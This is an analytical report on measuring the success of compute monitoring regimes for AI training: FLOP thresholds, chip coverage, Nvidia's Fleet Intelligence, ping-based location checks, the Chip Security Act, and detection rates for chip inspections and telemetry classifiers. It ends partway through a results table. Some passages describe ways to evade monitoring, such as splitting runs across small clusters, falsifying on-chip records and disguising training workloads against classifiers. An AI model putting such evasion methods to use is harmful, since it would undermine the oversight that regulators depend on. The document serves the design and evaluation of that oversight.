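# Measuring the success of a compute monitoring regime

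## What a compute monitoring regime watches and what it is meant to achieve

A compute monitoring regime is a system of rules and checks through which governments try to learn who is training large AI models and how large those models are. Its inspectors and analysts look at the specialised chips used for training, the data centres that house them, and the power they draw. No government runs a complete regime, but some laws already require developers to report on their largest models, and researchers have designed much stricter systems for a possible treaty between states.

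### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

Training is the stage in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they fit a large body of data. A training run is one such campaign. Its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that it takes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give two ways to estimate that number. For a language model, one can multiply the active parameters by the pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. Or one can work from the hardware:

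training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the result of an earlier step.

The formula shows why large runs need so many accelerators (chips built for AI computation). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of that time, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years. Meta used 16,384 of them, which would take about 67 days at the same utilisation. Most leading runs last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly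 defines large-scale use of compute as thousands of AI chips working for several months.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Each is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so that cluster comes to about 8,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on the number format, since the same chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Two analysts could therefore inventory the same building accurately and get totals that differ by a factor of two if they use different formats.

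A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, obtain a licence for it, or not carry it out. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found thresholds in four of them. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues (2025). The others are in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column of the table below applies the hardware formula at 40 per cent utilisation.

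| Proposal | Banned above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Cluster speed banned above (FLOP per second) | H100s that would reach the FLOP ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | about 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | about 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | about 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | about 320,000 |

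The two lower limits would have made Llama 3.1 405B illegal, and the other two proposals would have required a licence for it. Inspectors' tasks would also differ greatly. If a thousand H100s draw roughly one megawatt, inspectors would need to look for sites that draw a third of a megawatt under the strictest limit, and sites a thousand times larger under the loosest. Miotti and Aguirre narrow the gap somewhat by also capping the speed of a cluster. A cluster at Miotti's speed limit, about 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP. Even with these caps, a detection probability is hard to interpret without the threshold it applies to.

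Thresholds also change over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the limit over time. Regulators can assess only a limited number of models, which is a reason to raise it, and Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP on these grounds. Compute is also a proxy for what a model can do. Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether a technical limit, even a perfectly verified one, addresses the danger that prompted it. A regime can meet its own goals even if its threshold is set at the wrong level.

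### The three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. They derive three tasks from this principle, each with its own criterion of success.

One goal of a compute monitoring regime is to prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules. The regime meets this goal when "no monitored facility violates the agreement". Checking this is harder than counting chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the verification literature notes that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so the hardware alone doesn't show whether an owner who claims to be serving customers is telling the truth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the data centre keeps a register of what its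 chips did and verifiers confirm it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. A site with 100,000 H100s supplies 72 million H100-hours in a month, so verifiers would have to account for more than 90 per cent of those chip-hours to rule out such a run within that month.

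Bringing new chips under monitoring succeeds when all new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities. The narrow supply chain makes this easier. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip from the factory through packaging to its installation in a monitored building.

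Finally, the regime has to find hidden capacity. The criterion is that "all existing chips above the threshold are detected and enter monitored facilities". A country would declare most of its existing chips when it joins, and the search is for any that its government or companies left out. If the regime tracks new chips perfectly, this search happens only once, at entry, because no more chips can leak into unmonitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first task to become intractable as thresholds fall, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

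Their confidence in the other two deserves some caution because it rests on a last resort, which is that the authorities can cut the power to a site or halt chip production if monitoring leaves doubt. That is technically true, but the paper sets aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles. The less drastic tools are also immature. Baker and colleagues think that violators could probably get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them until research has advanced substantially, and Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of development. The three criteria are still useful definitions of success, however likely they are to be met.

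It is somewhat unclear whether the search for hidden capacity should count facilities or chips. Koopmanschap and Barten mostly write of single facilities above the threshold, but they also say that undetected chips can break the agreement if their combined compute exceeds the threshold. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together for a large run, which is one reason they prefer to track chips. Showing that no unknown facility is above the threshold meets a weaker standard than showing that the combined compute of all undetected chips is below it.

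### Reporting duties in force

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a compute threshold with legal force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and may pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows this one to three weeks before the main training begins. The provider's other duties include assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models both above and below the threshold must also document their training compute and hand over the figures on request. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not necessarily exempt it.

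These obligations began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes as less simple than their title suggested.

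The United States has no comparable federal duty. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The country now has a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists its commitments as internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as inviting companies to police themselves.

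Congress has been slower. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the state level, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires safety reports and notice of serious incidents, but not notice before a training run starts. In September, California added frameworks for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork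 of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though a federal standard has become more likely.

All of this depends mainly on what developers report about themselves. Erben and colleagues identify two ways reporting can fail. A provider can understate its compute, or it can fail to declare a model at all. To detect understatement, the Commission can compare the two estimates described above, one based on hardware and the other on parameters. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues consider only a gap of more than tenfold implausible enough to count as evidence of non-compliance. The comparison also relies on figures the provider supplies, so it would not expose false figures that are consistent with each other. To detect those, an official or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware, and about three quarters of the world's data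 centres are outside Europe. To find undeclared models, regulators would need information from cloud companies, whistleblowers or intelligence services, or from the chips themselves, through location laws and vendor telemetry.

### Activity, performance and outcome

There are three quite different things one might measure about a regime like this.

Activity measures count the work done under a monitoring regime, such as chips enrolled, sites inspected, notices received and information requests sent. They are easy to compile because the regulator already has the numbers in its files, but these counts alone don't measure compliance. Suppose the Commission received 60 notices of models above 10^25 FLOP. To know whether that was nearly all of them, it would need the true total, which is hard to estimate. When Erben and colleagues forecast it for dates up to August 2026, their confidence intervals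 stretched from 25 models to 2,007. Similarly, a regulator could double its inspections by visiting the same declared sites twice as often and still learn nothing about an undeclared cluster.

Performance measures describe how well the regime would catch a violation if one occurred. Detection probability is the chance of catching a violation of a stated kind within a stated time, and detection latency is the time from the start of a run to its discovery. The files do not contain either figure. If inspectors have caught four illegal runs, the detection rate is 100 per cent if there were four in total and 10 per cent if there were forty, but the files would not show the other thirty-six. The average latency of the caught runs is similarly biased, because it leaves out runs that inspectors have yet to find, which are likely to take longer to detect. Estimating either measure requires cases in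 which somebody already knows the truth, or a model of the signals that a run gives off and the instruments that might pick them up.

The regime's intended outcome is that no run above the threshold has escaped it. Each of the three criteria from Koopmanschap and Barten is likewise a claim about all cases, with wording such as "no facility" and "all chips". Counting successes cannot establish such a claim unless the total number of cases is also known. Production records might supply that total for new chips, but there is no complete list of hidden chips, since chips on such a list would no longer be hidden.

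A regime that catches 90 per cent of violations would detect none if none occurred. A regime that catches only 10 per cent would have a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of also detecting none if three occurred and the chance of catching each was independent. The second regime could even have carried out more inspections than the first.

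## The share of accelerators that report

Coverage is the share of all relevant computing capacity that the regime monitors:

coverage = monitored capacity ÷ total capacity

A regulator can use its own records to count the accelerators that report. The total number of accelerators includes chips that nobody has declared, so analysts have to estimate it by other means.

Capacity here means computing power, not the number of chips. It is the number of chips of each type times the speed of one chip, added up across types, and coverage is the monitored chips' share of the total. Suppose a country has 300,000 A100s and 100,000 H100s, and its regulator monitors every A100 and no H100. By count, coverage is 75 per cent. But an A100 is only about a third as fast as an H100, so the monitored chips are equivalent to 100,000 H100s out of a total of 200,000, and coverage is 50 per cent. If the unmonitored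 chips were twice as fast as an H100, as Nvidia's later Blackwell chips roughly are, coverage would be 33 per cent.

A count of chips can also understate a regime's coverage. Manufacturers can build monitoring features into new chips much more easily than they can add them to old ones. A regime that starts with the newest generation will cover a larger share of the world's computing power than of its chips, because newer chips are more powerful.

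### Estimating the total

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, a total they took from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

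An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch has traced only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific facilities, partly because it looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources such as permits and satellite images. A government with inspectors and legal powers could presumably locate many more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million to owners, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

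The unit of these figures is somewhat unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips, but they also use the unaccounted-for million as a rough bound on the largest hidden cluster, and they measure clusters in H100-equivalents. They don't convert between the two. If these are physical chips and the average one is twice as fast as an H100, the world has 40.4 million H100-equivalents, and a regime that monitors 10 million of them covers a quarter of the total, not half. The paper also dates Epoch's datasets to 2025, and manufacturers have shipped many more chips since.

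A small error in the estimated total can cause a large error in the number of chips thought to be unmonitored. Suppose a regime monitors 99 per cent of an estimated 20.2 million chips, which leaves 202,000 outside it. If the true total is 2 per cent higher than the estimate, about 606,000 chips are outside, three times as many, although coverage is still 97 per cent. The estimate could also be too high, because production figures include chips that have since failed or are still in a warehouse. Counting these inflates the number that seem to be missing.

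### What 99 per cent coverage leaves out

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s by the hardware formula, again at 40 per cent utilisation, and one of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320. A regime with 99 per cent coverage does not cover 202,000 of the 20.2 million chips. If each chip is as fast as an H100, those 202,000 are enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, or about 600 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

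The same arithmetic gives the coverage at which too few chips would remain outside for even one run:

maximum unmonitored share = threshold ÷ (total chips × speed of one chip × utilisation × running time)

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Coverage that leaves fewer chips than this |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 320 | above 99.998% |
| 10^25 | about 3,200 | above 99.98% |
| 10^26 | about 32,000 | above 99.84% |
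| 10^27 | about 320,000 | above 98.4% |

A developer could also spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over a full year, which would need only about 7,900 H100s and raise the required coverage to 99.96 per cent. No estimate of the world's stock of chips is anywhere near accurate enough to support such figures. Under a strict threshold, then, no level of coverage can by itself rule out a violation.

This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the chips outside the regime as a single pool. If the 202,000 chips belonged to thousands of unconnected owners with a few dozen each, none of them could complete even the 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days. The largest run possible outside the regime depends on how many chips one actor could bring together, which a coverage figure does not measure.

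If the world's stock of accelerators doubles while coverage stays at 99 per cent, the number of unreported accelerators also doubles. A regulator's reports would be more informative if they gave an estimate of this number in H100-equivalents, with its range of uncertainty, next to the percentage.

 

By that measure, the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for are a lot. A million H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the four proposed agreements would allow. They do not suggest that a cluster of that size exists, and they consider even 100,000 chips difficult to conceal in one facility.

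### From enrolment to a true report

The numerator is also hard to define, because "monitored" can mean several things. A chip is enrolled if its owner has registered it with the monitoring service. It is reporting if data from it has arrived within a stated period, such as the past week. A report is attested if it comes with cryptographic proof that it was sent by that particular chip and that nobody has altered the chip. None of this establishes that the owner's account of the chip's workload is true, so verifiers have to check that separately.

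Suppose a regime has 1 million chips in scope. Owners have enrolled 800,000, and 720,000 of those reported in the past week. Half of the reports carry an attestation, and verifiers have confirmed the declared workload for a tenth of the chips with attested reports. The regulator could truthfully publish coverage of 80, 72, 36 or 3.6 per cent, depending on whether it counts chips that are enrolled, reporting, attested or verified.

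Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as maintenance. If 1 per cent of the 800,000 enrolled chips are down on a given day, 8,000 are silent, more than twice as many as a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs. So a regulator would need to know how long each chip has been silent and whether the silent ones belong to the same owner.

Much of the telemetry comes from counters on the chip, which record data such as activity, power and errors. In principle, a regulator could use these counters to replace the assumed utilisation in the hardware formula with a measured one. But the most common utilisation counter records the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. A chip can show nearly 100 per cent on this counter while performing 40 per cent of the operations it could, and a regulator who confused the two would overestimate the size of a run by a factor of about 2.5.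 Counters that record how often the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active give a closer estimate of the operations performed. Distinguishing training from other heavy work is a separate step with its own error rates.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on what monitored chips do than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but only four include verification mechanisms on the chip itself, and three include re-running declared workloads.

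### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a service that collects this kind of data. It announced the service in December 2025 as an optional tool that customers would install themselves to help keep data centre chips running. The company stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and generally available.

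The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. As Nvidia describes it, the agent streams data on utilisation, memory bandwidth, power, temperature and faults to a cloud service, where the customer can view its chips by location. The agent can read data but cannot change the server's setup. Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

Attestation is a separate check, which runs daily or on demand:

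1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device, which traces back to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that the company recorded when it built the firmware.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail.

A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but it doesn't show what workload the chip is running. Nvidia also doesn't describe the signature as covering the utilisation and power data, which reaches the cloud through software on the customer's server.

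Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, can therefore enrol and report but cannot supply an attestation through this service. Fleet Intelligence does not support older Nvidia chips such as the A100, or accelerators from other makers, such as Google's TPUs.

The only public enrolment figure comes from Nvidia, which announced on 30 November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence "covers over 100,000 datacenter GPUs in the field" and that the number was growing. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million total, and fewer than the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Nvidia runs in its own cloud. Nvidia doesn't define "covers", so some of these chips may be enrolled but not currently reporting, and it doesn't say how many supply attestations.

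The data also does not go to a government by default. Nvidia presents the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. A regulator can therefore request the records, but this is weaker than continuous monitoring.

### Who joins a voluntary scheme

Companies with nothing to hide lose little by joining a monitoring scheme, while a company that plans to break the rules has a strong reason to stay out. Coverage can therefore rise a lot without reaching the operators who matter most.

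Suppose 20 of 1,000 operators would carry out a forbidden run if they could. If 60 per cent of the 980 law-abiding operators join the scheme and 5 per cent of the other 20 do (one operator), it has 589 members and covers 59 per cent of operators. If a publicity campaign then raises membership among the law-abiding to 90 per cent, coverage rises to 88 per cent, but the scheme still includes only one of the 20.

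The campaign would still help inspectors find potential violators. Before it, they would have to search 411 non-members to find 19 potential violators, or about one in 22. Afterwards, there would be 117 non-members, and about one in six would be a potential violator. High voluntary coverage mainly makes the search outside the scheme easier, provided that the regulator has a list of the operators who haven't joined, which it doesn't have for undeclared clusters.

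Nvidia has started to make membership compulsory for some customers. *Tom's Hardware* reported in November, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The announcement of 30 November went further, requiring Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

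This should reduce the selection problem, but a seller's requirement works best on customers who want to keep buying from that seller. Many chips reach their users indirectly. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that server makers, distributors and resellers may each handle a chip before its eventual user receives it. Each sale is an opportunity to divert the chip. By one estimate that Tavenner quotes, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A rule for neoclouds would not cover chips diverted before they reached one.

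### Locating a chip by its response time

Because of smuggling, much of the recent work on monitoring concerns a narrower question, which is whether an exported chip is still in the country it was sold to. The leading technique is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. This sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

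maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

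A slow reply is harder to interpret because congestion and indirect routes add delay. A chip that replies after 40 milliseconds might be in China, or in Singapore on a poor connection. The method can therefore clear a chip with some confidence, but a failed check is only a reason to investigate.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that methods of locating chips by communication delay are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls. It judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap, and suggested combining it with a central registry of chips. Fleet Intelligence seems to use a similar approach. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it assesses location from server telemetry and communication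 delays.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported by Voltgrid News. That corresponds to an error of roughly a third of a millisecond in the measured round-trip time. That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. A compute monitoring regime would often need to know the building, because a chip in an undeclared cluster 10 miles from the declared data centre would pass the same test.

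An accelerator's location also reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article objects to location tracking in general and also argues that it isn't feasible at scale. The feasibility argument seems weaker than the one about use, since Nvidia now requires a form of location tracking from a whole class of customers.

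### CSET's comparison of pings and inspections

In 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of the main ways to check where exported chips are. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they reviewed five categories: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

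They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The authors recommend that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria.

A simulation of more than 10 million scenarios compared the two methods that qualified, inspections and pings, on cost and on how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

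Inspections would be expensive. Suppose 100 chips are missing from a hall that should hold 10,000. An inspector who checks 100 inventory entries at random has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, and needs to check about 300 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. An inspector then has to return the next year to repeat the check, whereas a server can ping all 10,000 chips every day at little extra cost.

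The result is strong evidence that pings are the cheaper method. The ten million scenarios show that the ranking holds across the chosen range of assumptions, but they are not observations of smuggling. Detections per dollar also differs from detection probability, since a method could find the most diverted chips per dollar and still miss most of them. If a regime is meant to show that no large group of chips is missing, the total number of diverted chips it fails to detect matters more than the cost of each detection.

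Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations, and he recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. He expects location checks to help mainly by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make checks like these mandatory for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, and would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

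The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require a security mechanism on covered chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not cryptographic proofs) and pings.

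With daily pings, the Department of Commerce could in principle find out what share of exported chips had answered in the past 24 hours, while with periodic audits it would know what share somebody had seen at the last visit. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, as inspections must be to catch anyone.

Even full compliance would fall far short of covering all the world's accelerators. The quoted wording applies to chips that go abroad or change hands there, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States. It also appears to leave out chips already abroad that stay with their current owner. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that companies would keep the location data unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That addresses a concern about surveillance, but it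 also means that no public body would automatically have the figures needed to compute coverage.

Industry has mostly objected on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's account of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November it announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which supports Foster's account at least on basic feasibility. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, since a tool that works for 100,000 chips with cooperative owners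 might do much worse with owners who are trying to defeat it.

China's government has also objected, though to the wider package of export controls. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that members of Congress moved in July to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. His was the last approval the package needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

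Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the defence bill text released on 8 December included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. If the bill passes with the one-year deadline from the March version, the tracking requirement might not take effect until late 2027. Commerce could move faster. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out several methods that could be in place within about a year. However, BIS would have to oversee them, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

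## Detection and false-alarm rates at monitored sites

A chip that reports every day can still be running work that its owner has not declared. For every cluster it knows about, a regime therefore needs a way to decide whether the cluster is training a large model. Verifiers can inspect chips for records of past work, or measure what the chips are doing now. Either way, each decision has one of four outcomes:

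| | Verifier raises an alarm | Verifier raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster is carrying out a prohibited run | Hit | Miss |
| The cluster is doing permitted work | False alarm | Correct clearance |

Two rates summarise the table:

detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct clearances)

Detection and false-alarm rates mean little without each other, since a verifier who always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100 per cent. Researchers more often quote accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, but this depends on the mix of cases. If 50 of 1,000 recordings show training, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95 per cent accurate.

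### Inspecting a random sample of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should store evidence of their own past work. The design has four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, firmware on the chip copies the part of the model's parameters held in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact copy would produce.
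2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a list of all those the developer owns, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the fingerprints.
4. The developer supplies the transcript behind each fingerprint, and the verifier checks that training in the way it describes would have produced those parameters.

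A single fingerprint from a prohibited run is enough to expose it, so inspectors only need to find one of the chips that took part. If a fraction f of the chips took part and inspectors sample n of them, each sampled chip has a chance of 1 − f of being innocent, and the chance that all n are innocent is about (1 − f)^n. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f = 1 per cent of items are irregular, a random sample of n = 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, as in the earlier example of chips missing from a hall. When f is small, a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of roughly 3 ÷ f items.

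Since f is the run's share of the chips being sampled, the same run is much easier to find at a known site than in the world's stock. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s would occupy 32 per cent of a site with 100,000, and inspectors would need to sample eight chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the run could be anywhere among 20.2 million chips of that speed, they would need to sample about 1,900. For a run of 10^24 FLOP on 320 chips in that same stock, they would need to sample about 190,000.

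Shavit's full formula also accounts for chips that took part in the training run but stored no fingerprint during the inspection period. If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average and the period lasts 30 days, about 5 per cent of the chips would have none, which lowers the chance of detection in the 300-chip example from 95 to 94 per cent. Using fewer chips for longer would barely help a developer, because inspectors would have more rounds in which to find them.

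Shavit used the formula to estimate how many inspectors a worldwide regime would need. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is the same order of magnitude as today's stock. A 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, the regime would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This detection rate applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because fingerprints from before the threshold are not evidence of a violation.

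These figures depend on accurate records. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access and enough resources can defeat a chip's security features, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. If half of the chips used in the violation in the 300-chip example held false records that passed inspection, the chance of detection would fall from 95 to 78 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be zero for any sample size.

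The list of chips also has to be complete, because inspectors cannot sample a chip not on it. One developer's list may not be enough if several developers each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit suggests sampling from everyone's chips as a single pool. Some chips would be exempt from logging, at least initially, because owners use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners let the verifier monitor.

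Inspections can also produce false alarms. Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same parameters, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences between the transcript and the fingerprinted copy. If the tolerance is too tight, the verifier would wrongly accuse honest developers. Shavit leaves open how to design a reliable test.

### Classifying workloads from telemetry

A verifier can avoid most of this by classifying the chip's activity as it happens. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme that uses only high-level measurements, such as power draw and the traffic between servers, so inspectors would not need to see the developer's code. Training and inference (the use of a finished model) differ in these measurements. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, because the chip also has to compute how each parameter should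 change and then update it.

In early tests, classifiers identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari's review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But when the review appeared in April, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on users who were trying to disguise their work.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) describes a classifier meant to detect training from nine standard counters on Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, memory use and utilisation, read once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. The classifier was a random forest, which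 combines the outputs of many decision trees by vote.

The disguises came in 20 families, developed over five rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new disguises and then tried to defeat it again. In the last round, the person designing the disguises could examine the classifier. The researchers also left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, to measure how well it would detect disguises it had not been trained on.

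| Test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| All recordings, disguised ones included | 98.2% |
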